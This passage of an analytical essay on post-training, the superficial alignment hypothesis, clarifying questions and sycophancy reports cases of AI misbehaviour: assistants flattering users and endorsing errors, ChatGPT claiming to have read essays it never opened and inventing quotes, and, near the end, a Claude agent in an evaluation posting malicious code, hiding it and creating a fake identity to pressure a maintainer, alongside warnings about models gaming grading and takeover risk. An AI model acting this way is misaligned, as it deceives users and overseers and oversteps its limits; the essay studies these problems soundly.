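The larger Llama model scored 4.62 with only one sample answer in the prompt. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so whatever the model needed to give these answers was either in its weights or in the prompt, which was about a thousand tokens long. This is stronger evidence than the prefix that narrowed InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3, because here the prompted base model sometimes beat the post-trained one. Yu and colleagues later used the URIAL prompt to have base models explain what speakers meant.

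However, much of the improvement came from presentation. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with plain sample answers and no description of the assistant, even though those samples also showed that an answer should follow a request. The researchers caution that models may still need training for mathematics, coding and work as agents.

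### Training without general instructions

Hewitt and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning has to include instructions. They trained base models on LIMA's responses with the requests deleted, so the data could not show how a response depends on a request. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting this to produce nonsense. They also trained models on single tasks, such as writing a poem with a given title. An AI judge compared each model's responses to general requests with those of the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on LIMA's examples. The table shows how often the judge preferred the response-only or single-task model, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

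| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

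When someone asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose. The model trained on maths also answered, though it often ended unrelated answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did. The model trained on chess wrote out a chess game, as it did for almost every request.

The researchers suggest that training on responses alone works because base models already associate requests with suitable responses. They took pairs of requests with their responses and tested whether a model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other request:

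$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{request}) > p(\text{other response} \mid \text{request})$$

The base version of Llama 2 7B passed 80.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 77.4%. A model that ignored the request would pass half the time. The test may understate the association because it doesn't adjust for length, so a long correct response can score lower than a short wrong one just because it has more tokens. But two randomly chosen responses usually concern different subjects, so a model can match a request for tiramisu with a tiramisu recipe by topic alone. A more informative test would compare two edits of the tenant's email, one that corrects only the grammar and one that also softens the tone.

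The three rules are the smallest change in the study. They adjust the base model's probability for each next token w, given the text so far, x:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the model increasingly likely to stop as its response gets longer. Another lowers the probability of any token already used in the response. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For instance, it subtracts 4 from the score of the angle bracket that opens a new turn in the chat format. This multiplies the bracket's probability by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, before the division by Z(x).

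Suppose that after the question about the capital of France, the base model gives that bracket a probability of 0.6, "Paris" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The rule reduces 0.6 to about 0.011. Dividing by the new total of 0.411 raises "Paris" to about 0.73. The rule contains no information about France or what anyone wants. None of the three rules depends on the request, so everything in the response that fits this request comes from the base model.

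All three rules were necessary. Removing the rule about stopping, for example, lowered the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%. Part of a base model's apparent failure to follow instructions is therefore a failure to stop after following them.

A win rate of 22.9% or 24.4% is still a clear loss, and the winning model was trained on only about 1,000 examples. A rough estimate using the Bradley–Terry model puts the unchanged Llama model 3.7 points behind its fine-tuned rival, the model trained on poems 1.2 points behind, and the one trained on responses alone 0.3 points behind, so training on poems closed about two thirds of the gap. But the same 22.9% could come from a model that does slightly worse on every request or from one that matches its rival on 46% of requests and fails at the rest. Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three sample answers they print from the rule-based model is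 really good.

Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instructions and responses, so the researchers repeated the training experiments with OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any. The results were similar. However, ordinary web pages contain many questions with answers, so OLMo may still have learned from some during pretraining.

### How much information a change contains

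The second premise requires a measure of how small a change is. A thousand examples, a prompt and three rules are hard to compare, so *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) measures all such changes in bits.

They define a task T by the inputs that can occur, how probable each one is, and a function that scores the outputs. In school maths, the input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the output "five" would score 1 and any wrong answer 0. The complexity of the task given a model is then

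$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the target score, and P_θ is a program that can use the weights. The complexity is the length of the shortest such program whose average score reaches the target. This length includes any prompt, training examples or new weights in the program, but not the original model.

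Suppose the target is 70% on school maths. One program reaches it by fine-tuning the model on examples that take up a million bits, and another, only 4,000 bits long in total, reaches it by adding a prompt. The task's complexity given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target, so it is at most 4,000 bits. Without the model, a program would need its own way of reading English and planning calculations, and might have to be billions of bits long. The difference between the two complexities is how much information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks that are complex on their own can be done well by adding a short program to a pretrained model.

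No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A similarly short program raised Olmo 3 7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The code for the prompting methods alone takes up about 3,700 bits, which leaves very little room for examples in programs this short.

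Base models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best maths score, 67.6%. It needed about 3 megabytes to reach 68.5%, its best score on IFEval, the test of exact instructions. A smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving at maths until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

That last figure is a poor guide to how much SmolLM3 had to learn. The model has 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each, so a program of this size is in effect a complete new set of weights. The compressed maths training data took up only about 4 megabytes, and a program could instead store that data and repeat the training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues stress that all their lengths are upper limits.

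After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved performance. For Olmo 3 7B, post-training made the program needed for strong performance hundreds or thousands of times shorter. The researchers interpret this as post-training bringing out knowledge the model gained in pretraining. But a short program would also be enough if post-training had taught the model something new, because the program's length does not include anything already in the post-trained weights. The developers post-trained the Olmo 3 models on 45 billion tokens, including training material for both the maths and the instruction tests. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's maths score to 82.8%, while the best score any program got from its base model was 58.4%.

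Half a kilobyte may also be enough to matter. The note "this message is for you, and the sender wants a reply" is much shorter, but could completely change how someone responds to a message. Steele and colleagues' two-step prompt about nested beliefs contained little information compared with the model, but greatly improved the model's answers.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate bringing out an ability, which they call elicitation, from teaching one. They measure how much a model learns from n training examples that also helps on new ones:

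$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits, the model has learned 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 bits of useful information. If the labels are coin flips, the model can memorise them, but its expected loss on new ones stays at 1 bit, so the measure is about zero.

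When a model has already learned several ways of responding, a single example can be enough to pick one out. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one sample answer shows which kind the user wants. Teaching a new ability usually takes longer, because the model has to see examples of every part of that ability. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a quick early improvement may only mean that the model has learned the answer format.

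Experiments are consistent with the view that post-training brings out abilities a model already has. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in one example can be enough for it to reach a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

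*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that no amount of post-training can elicit an ability that a model did not acquire in pretraining. If eliciting means bringing out what is already there, this is true by definition, but it doesn't follow that post-training cannot add anything. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can either elicit existing abilities or create new ones, depending on whether they make new behaviours reachable. But a base model gives almost any response some tiny probability, so someone has to decide how improbable a response must be to count as out of reach.

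### Gains that continue with more data

If post-training only selected a format, a few examples should be enough and further ones should add little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned several base models on up to 10,000 or so examples per task and found that performance kept rising. It roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

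P is the percentage of correct answers, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For Llama 3 8B on school maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives about 48% at 1,000 examples and 62% at 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. In the instruction-following tests, the same increase multiplied the score by only 1.12 or 1.21, depending on the training data. The hypothesis therefore fits simple instruction following better than maths.

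The models' mistakes showed a similar difference. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept declining as the data grew. Fine-tuning could also add facts. After the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining, it correctly answered 65% of simple questions about them, up from 8%. A copy first trained to reason in steps reached 81% and was much better at combining the new facts with older ones.

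Another of their results casts doubt on the evidence for the hypothesis. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems:

| Test | LIMA examples | Maths examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to school maths problems | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Comparisons won, with GPT-4o as judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o strongly preferred the model that was usually wrong, apparently because it answered like a chatbot. GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model on questions that required combining two facts, so such judges are not always misled. But the evidence from LIMA, URIAL and Hewitt and colleagues consists largely of preferences or ratings. Some of the small changes may have made models sound like assistants and raised their scores more than the quality of their answers.

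Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that continued gains do not refute the hypothesis, because a short program can score highly even if a perfect score takes far more information. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% in maths with a program the size of one photograph, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This answers the objection but weakens the hypothesis, which can now hold even if post-training teaches a great deal, as long as a model can do fairly well without it. The researchers also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for a change to count as superficial.

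### Plain requests and unstated goals

Most of this evidence concerns the requested task. IFEval checks only rules that the user has stated, and a request for a recipe is almost as explicit. A model that needs only half a kilobyte to handle such requests might need much more to notice an unstated wish, such as a tenant's wish for a calmer email, but these studies did not measure that.

LIMA did worst on sensitive prompts when the user had a malicious aim but left it implicit. Zhou and colleagues gave it 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten that had a malicious aim. In one prompt, a user whose baby kept waking because a neighbour's dog barked at night wanted to slip something into the dog's food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain how to give it.

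This could mean that 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model to infer people's aims. But LIMA might have inferred the user's plan and answered anyway, since only 13 of its training examples showed the assistant refusing some or all of a request. Training on more refusals would not by itself show which explanation is right, because the model could learn to refuse any message about drugging animals, including one from a vet. Researchers would have to vary the user's aim while keeping the wording of the request the same, as Kwon did with praise and criticism, and then compare base and post-trained models.

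### Whether treating text as a request is part of understanding it

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that post-training makes a model treat a user's message as a request. They disagree about whether post-training also improves the model's understanding of the message or only gets the model to use the understanding it already had.

Understanding a request evidently does not require any inclination to carry it out. Someone who reads "Please close the window" in a novel understands the sentence without getting up to close a window. Similarly, a base model that continues "Write me a poem about cats" with the next line of the message, instead of writing the poem, could in principle understand the words as well as an assistant does.

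Understanding the communicative intention behind a request includes recognising that it is a request and whom it is for, even if it doesn't include complying. A dinner guest who hears the host say "Please close the window" and takes it for a line from a play knows what the sentence means, but misses that the host wants something from them now. On Grice's account, the host intends the guest to recognise this.

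A base model is often reasonably uncertain whether a question comes from someone who wants a reply, because the question about France looks the same in a quiz as in a chat. Post-training teaches the model that text in a certain position comes from a user who wants a reply. This information takes few bits and adds no facts about France or cats, so the change looks superficial when researchers measure its size. But it is still information about what the user wants, which the model may not have had before.

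The experiment with three rules suggests that a base model may also have some of this information if the format provides it. Hewitt and colleagues put each request between markers labelled "user" and "assistant", so the rules only had to discourage the model from starting another turn, hedging, repeating itself or running on. But the labels were not essential for training on responses alone, which still won 41.8% of comparisons when the researchers replaced them with "A" and "B".

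A habit of obeying instructions would not be enough for understanding. If a user asks for a French translation of an email that contains the sentence "Please send me the file", a good assistant translates the sentence rather than looking for a file. A model that treated every imperative as an order would get this wrong, although it would do well on a test containing only direct requests. To get it right, the model has to distinguish what the user is asking for from what the email's writer asked of someone else. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice with that distinction, because people in stories, letters and news reports often quote what others want.

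## When rater approval and user intent differ

A model can work out exactly what a user is asking for and still earn more reward by doing something else, because preference training rewards the response that a rater prefers on reading it. The rater sees the request, x, and the response, y, but not the user's intention, i. Even a perfectly fair rater who cared only about helping the user would have to average over the intentions that could lie behind the request:

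$$r(x,y) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\,U(y,i)$$

Here P(i | x) is the probability that someone who writes x has intention i, and U(y, i) is how well response y serves a user with that intention.

Suppose that six in ten people who upload a report and write "Can you cut this down?" want a one-page summary, and the rest want the whole report with less padding. If the response a person wants earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, a summary averages 0.6 and a trimmed report 0.4. Training then favours summaries for everyone who sends this message, including the four in ten who wanted a trimmed report and will have to ask again.

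Actual raters are further from the user than this ideal one:

- They are usually different people, as InstructGPT's contractors were.
- They usually judge a single response. If the assistant asks whether the user wants a summary or a trimmed report, the rater sees a reply with no report in it, because the benefit comes only after the user answers.
- They judge how a response looks, since they seldom see what comes of it. A confident explanation of a tax rule may beat a hesitant but accurate one, and the rater will not be there when the tax office writes.
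- They may like agreement and praise, or assume that the user would, whether or not either helps.

### Questions that models did not ask

People who are unsure what someone means can ask for clarification. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models asked for it in conversations where people had.

The researchers counted three grounding acts. A clarification request checks what the other person meant, as when a student compares being class leader to being president and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker has already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding. Putting "OK" in front of a question can help tell the first two apart. "OK, do you mean the red one?" sounds odd, so the question is probably a clarification request.

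The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages.

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, with decreases of 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarification requests. The gap depended heavily on the setting. Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%, but in the English lessons the rates were almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.6%. Even people rarely asked for clarification, doing so in fewer than 4% of messages in every collection.

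An assistant that asked a question in every message would have a high rate and be very irritating. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured whether models used grounding acts in the same places as people, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the model and the person agree about whether to use the act, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if they placed their acts at random. Suppose a person asks follow-up questions in 28 of 100 messages and a model asks them in 20, including 9 of the same messages. They agree on 70 messages but would agree on about 63 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.18.

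To test the effects of training, the researchers fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on example conversations and then trained it with DPO. The table shows the results for emotional support. In the human column, kappa measures the agreement between two people.

| Measure | Human | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Messages that acknowledge | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
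| Messages that ask for clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Kappa, follow-up questions | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Kappa, acknowledgements | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Kappa, clarification requests | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training "erodes" grounding. In this experiment, it worsened the placement of grounding acts but did not make them less frequent. The DPO model asked fewer follow-up questions, but it acknowledged more often than the human supporters did, and the share of messages with any grounding act rose from about 33% to 36%. Saying "I see" also helps an assistant that has misunderstood much less than asking a question does.

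The differences in placement are small, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap in every row. DPO also started from the one of ten SFT versions that agreed best with people, and its high agreement may have been partly luck. But that would not explain why agreement kept falling as DPO continued, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. The effects were larger in Llama models trained on real human feedback. After DPO, those models used grounding acts 12.1% less often on average, and their agreement with people fell by 42.5%. After PPO, the decreases were 7.0% and 39.0%.

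The training data are a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the collection of AI-generated preferences used for Mistral, 13.77% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. Training on these pairs would have discouraged questions, but DPO should encourage them if the preferred responses contain more questions than the rejected ones. The study is therefore good evidence that the preference data of 2023 taught small models to answer without checking what the user meant, but much weaker evidence that preference training necessarily has this effect.

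Shaikh and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings where appropriate. Its follow-up rate nearly quadrupled to 42.3%, well above the human rate, and they concluded that prompting alone could not close the gap. But its kappa for follow-ups also rose from 0.12 to 0.26, so the extra questions were not placed at random. The prompt did not improve the placement of clarification requests.

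How closely a model matches a human supporter is also an imperfect measure of how well it serves the person who wants support. Two people given the same conversation often disagreed about when to ask a question, and either choice may have been fine.

### Agreement in preference data

Raters can also reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on an argument or a poem if the user said they liked it or had written it. If the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, although each could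 name the right poet when asked.

To see whether raters encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then predicted the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \phi_k\Big)$$

Here φ_k is 1 if response A has more of feature k, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α_k is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

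Preference training can amplify a small preference among raters. Suppose two replies differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters prefer that one 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, the optimal policy gives the agreeable one with probability 56% when the KL penalty coefficient β is 1. When β is 0.1, that probability rises to 92%, so the model agrees much more often than raters preferred it to.

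As Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated more of their mistakes. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. When the researchers instead generated up to 32 responses and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

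The researchers also wrote replies to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most convincing endorsements from thousands of attempts.

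Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were crowd workers who had not written the messages, so the replies were not flattering them. They could not look anything up and may have found a false explanation convincing. Their apparent preference for sycophancy may therefore partly be a preference for replies that seem correct, and more polite or independent-minded raters would not fix that.

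### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with a user is often appropriate because the user's claim is valid. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore had an AI judge assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far the response supported it. They compared preferred and rejected responses in three collections of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

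| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement was modest overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, so some of the advantage they found for matching users' beliefs probably came from cases where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own messages. Those voters favoured support for moral and personal claims that the judge considered wrong (+23.4). Raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, had a slight preference the other way.

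These results weaken the idea that models flatter because people generally like flattery. Preference training could still contribute, because a model rewarded in many cases for warranted agreement could learn to agree even with someone who is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three collections to see whether this happens.

The effect was larger when an assistant had information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Such profiles are supposed to help an assistant work out what someone wants, but in this test the profiles also made it more likely to tell users what they already believed.

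### Approval from users themselves

These problems can also arise when users do the rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Within days, people were sharing examples of the model praising trivial messages and endorsing dangerous decisions. It congratulated one user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication.

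OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. It later explained that the votes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also admitted releasing the update although some internal testers had doubts.

The users who wrote the messages cast these votes, so the problem can't have been raters misreading someone else's message. A thumbs-up records how a user feels when reading a response. Someone who wants to stay well but also wants to hear that stopping their medication was brave may give a thumbs-up to a response that satisfies the second wish and works against the first. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that a reward signal can reduce sycophancy, since the older one had been doing so.

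The failure happened despite a written rule. 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, had already that February called for honest feedback over unfounded praise. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* says the company had also begun collecting difficult prompts to test whether models followed the document.

A smaller case from that June shows how praise can get in the way of a practical goal. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and published screenshots of the conversation. Stone and Stojnić (2026) retell it in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. When Guinzburg asked how it would know which essays were strongest, ChatGPT replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would, looking for voice, structure and originality.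 She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" without having opened the link.

When Guinzburg became suspicious, ChatGPT wrote that it was reading every word, and quoted lines that were not in the essays. It eventually wrote that it had been unable to retrieve one essay's text, but still falsely implied that it had read others.

Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays, and her underlying goal was to interest an agent. Praising every essay helped with neither, because it gave her no reason to send one instead of another. But sycophancy was only part of the failure. ChatGPT also made up the contents of a text it could not see, which chatbots do even when users aren't hoping for praise. One conversation also cannot show how ChatGPT would have responded if she had asked for harsh criticism.

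### Detecting the wrong thing

Sycophancy could mean that a model has failed to detect what the user wants, or that it is good at detecting what would please the user and acts on that.

ChatGPT's list of what an agent looks for is some evidence for the second explanation, since ChatGPT described the right standard but did not apply it. Sharma and colleagues offer better evidence. When they added a user's request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, the same model favoured sycophantic responses less often. It could evidently distinguish many of the truthful responses from the flattering ones, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect the difference.

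Other results can be explained without assuming that the model is good at inferring what people think. "I really like this poem" and "I really dislike this poem" state the user's attitude, so an assistant could bias its feedback by matching the tone of that one sentence. When Claude 1.3 apologised on 98% of questions, it hardly distinguished users who had spotted an error from users who were checking. In ordinary conversation, people who say "I don't think that's right" often have a reason, so an assistant that backs down may have mistaken a request to check the answer for a correction.

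The Meta study supports the same conclusion. Inappropriate agreement also increased when the models received a conversation with a different person, though not when they received a long analytical text. Personal conversation of any kind seems to have made the models more agreeable. If they had been inferring what this particular user wanted to hear, somebody else's conversation should have had little effect.

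The same behaviour can also be right for one user and wrong for another. Kwon's models often gave feedback on a birdhouse to someone who wanted only recognition, whereas Guinzburg received admiration when the task required judgement. A rule such as "praise people who share their work" would fix the first mistake but cause the second. Sycophantic models therefore seem to detect something real about users, often just their attitude or hope of approval, and give it too much weight relative to their goal. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations in a particular model would need to keep the hope of approval constant, vary the goal, and examine both the activations and the reply.

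### Rewarding what happens later

Developers can reward a response based on how the conversation turns out. In the report example, suppose that the time and annoyance of answering a clarifying question reduce the value to the user by 0.1, and that the assistant then does the right thing. Asking is then worth 0.9, while guessing by writing a summary is worth 0.6. A rater who saw only the first reply might give the question 0.2 and the summary 0.6, which would train the model to guess.

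Asking is not always better, even over the whole conversation. If 95% of people who wrote that message wanted a summary, guessing would be worth 0.95. With a cost of c, a question that settles the matter is worth asking only when

$$\max_i P(i \mid x) < 1 - c$$

An assistant must estimate the probabilities well to follow this rule, so it cannot avoid inferring intent by always asking. Training on outcomes could teach it when a question is worth asking, which a general instruction to ask more questions does not.

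Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026), in *Prism*, trained a model to ask questions in a sensible order. When someone is planning a trip, the choice of activities depends on the destination, so the model asks about the destination first. It puts questions that don't depend on one another into a single table. It uses a dataset of 429 common intents, and the details each one requires, to decide the order.

The training simulates many conversations between the model and a user, rates each clarifying question by how the rest of the conversation goes, and fine-tunes the model on the best conversations, using SFT and DPO. The reward for a conversation is roughly

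$$R \approx \sum_k \mathrm{importance}_k \times \mathrm{confidence}_k$$

where k runs over the tokens of the final response. If "Okinawa" has an importance of 0.9, and the user's answer raises the model's confidence in that token from 0.3 to 0.95, its contribution rises from 0.27 to about 0.86.

Only 11.5% of the resulting model's questions had logical conflicts. Users rated their interactions with it 14.4% higher than those with Mistral-Interact, an earlier model that asks its questions one at a time, and the average task took 34.8% less time. Both models ask questions, so these gains show the value of asking in a good order rather than the value of asking at all. Still, the result shows that DPO can be part of training a model to clarify what people want, which supports the view that the data caused much of the decline in Shaikh and colleagues' experiment.

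However, the reward measures the model's confidence, not the user's success. A model that became sure of the wrong destination would still score well. A reward based on whether the trip went well would be closer to the goal, but the result might arrive months later and depend on the weather. Users' own reports can be premature, since someone in Guinzburg's position might have been delighted until the agent replied. Another limitation is that the simulated users know what they want, while people often discover it as they go.

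These studies give little evidence of how well the best current assistants handle a vague request over several turns. Shaikh and colleagues tested models from 2023, which newer ones have replaced. The Meta study covered newer models but scored only one reply to each message, so a model had no chance to correct itself. On single questions, at least one recent open model, Qwen3-VL in *AmbiSteer*, could ask for clarification but rarely did so unless instructed to.

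### Writing down what faithfulness means

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, and not just follow instructions literally. In the 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) already warned of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The assistant was supposed to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask when appropriate.

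The new document distinguishes using information about a user from telling them what they want to hear. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers who has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may use that priority if it states that it is doing so and lets the user correct it. Users can also ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because the user might like it. Stating the assumption instead of asking a clarifying question gives the user an immediate answer and still lets them object.

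In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the advice to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and to check when users might not endorse it on reflection. But thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. A harder case would be someone who says they want honest criticism but is clearly about to cry.

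A model can apply such principles only if it already has some grasp of the concepts in them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's constitution, which relies on words such as "helpful", and quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who credits pretraining with giving models that grasp. Written principles therefore depend on the kind of understanding that, according to the prediction argument, a base model can acquire, and they state how the model should use it.

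Principles can also go wrong when they are turned into rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge grade a small Llama model using criteria based on values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played them down. The researchers had deliberately chosen 20 values likely to have this effect, while randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The result therefore shows that training on kind-sounding principles can make a model too agreeable, but it doesn't show that principles generally have this effect.

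OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise it.

### Gaming the grade

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. As Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano's argument begins with the claim that training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In his introduction to the lectures, Rob Wiblin adds that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

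Christiano's example is far more serious than flattery. In a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second identity, posing as a user, to argue that its request was reasonable.

The example shows why better inference of what people want would not be enough. To invent a sympathetic user, an agent has to anticipate what would persuade the maintainer, which takes nearly the same ability as serving the maintainer well. A model trained to please raters could likewise become better at understanding them and use this to win approval it does not deserve. The example does not show that human ratings caused the agent's behaviour, because the agent was pursuing an assigned task.

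Raters will also find it harder to notice errors as the work gets more difficult. Christiano says in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers already had trouble with hard misconceptions, and a rater checking a month of an agent's research would have much more.

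Training models on examples of good behaviour may help less than hoped. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that holds for intent, a model that has learned to ask what a user wants from a holiday plan may still guess when the user needs a legal letter. Similarly, a model that has stopped praising bad poems may still praise bad business plans.

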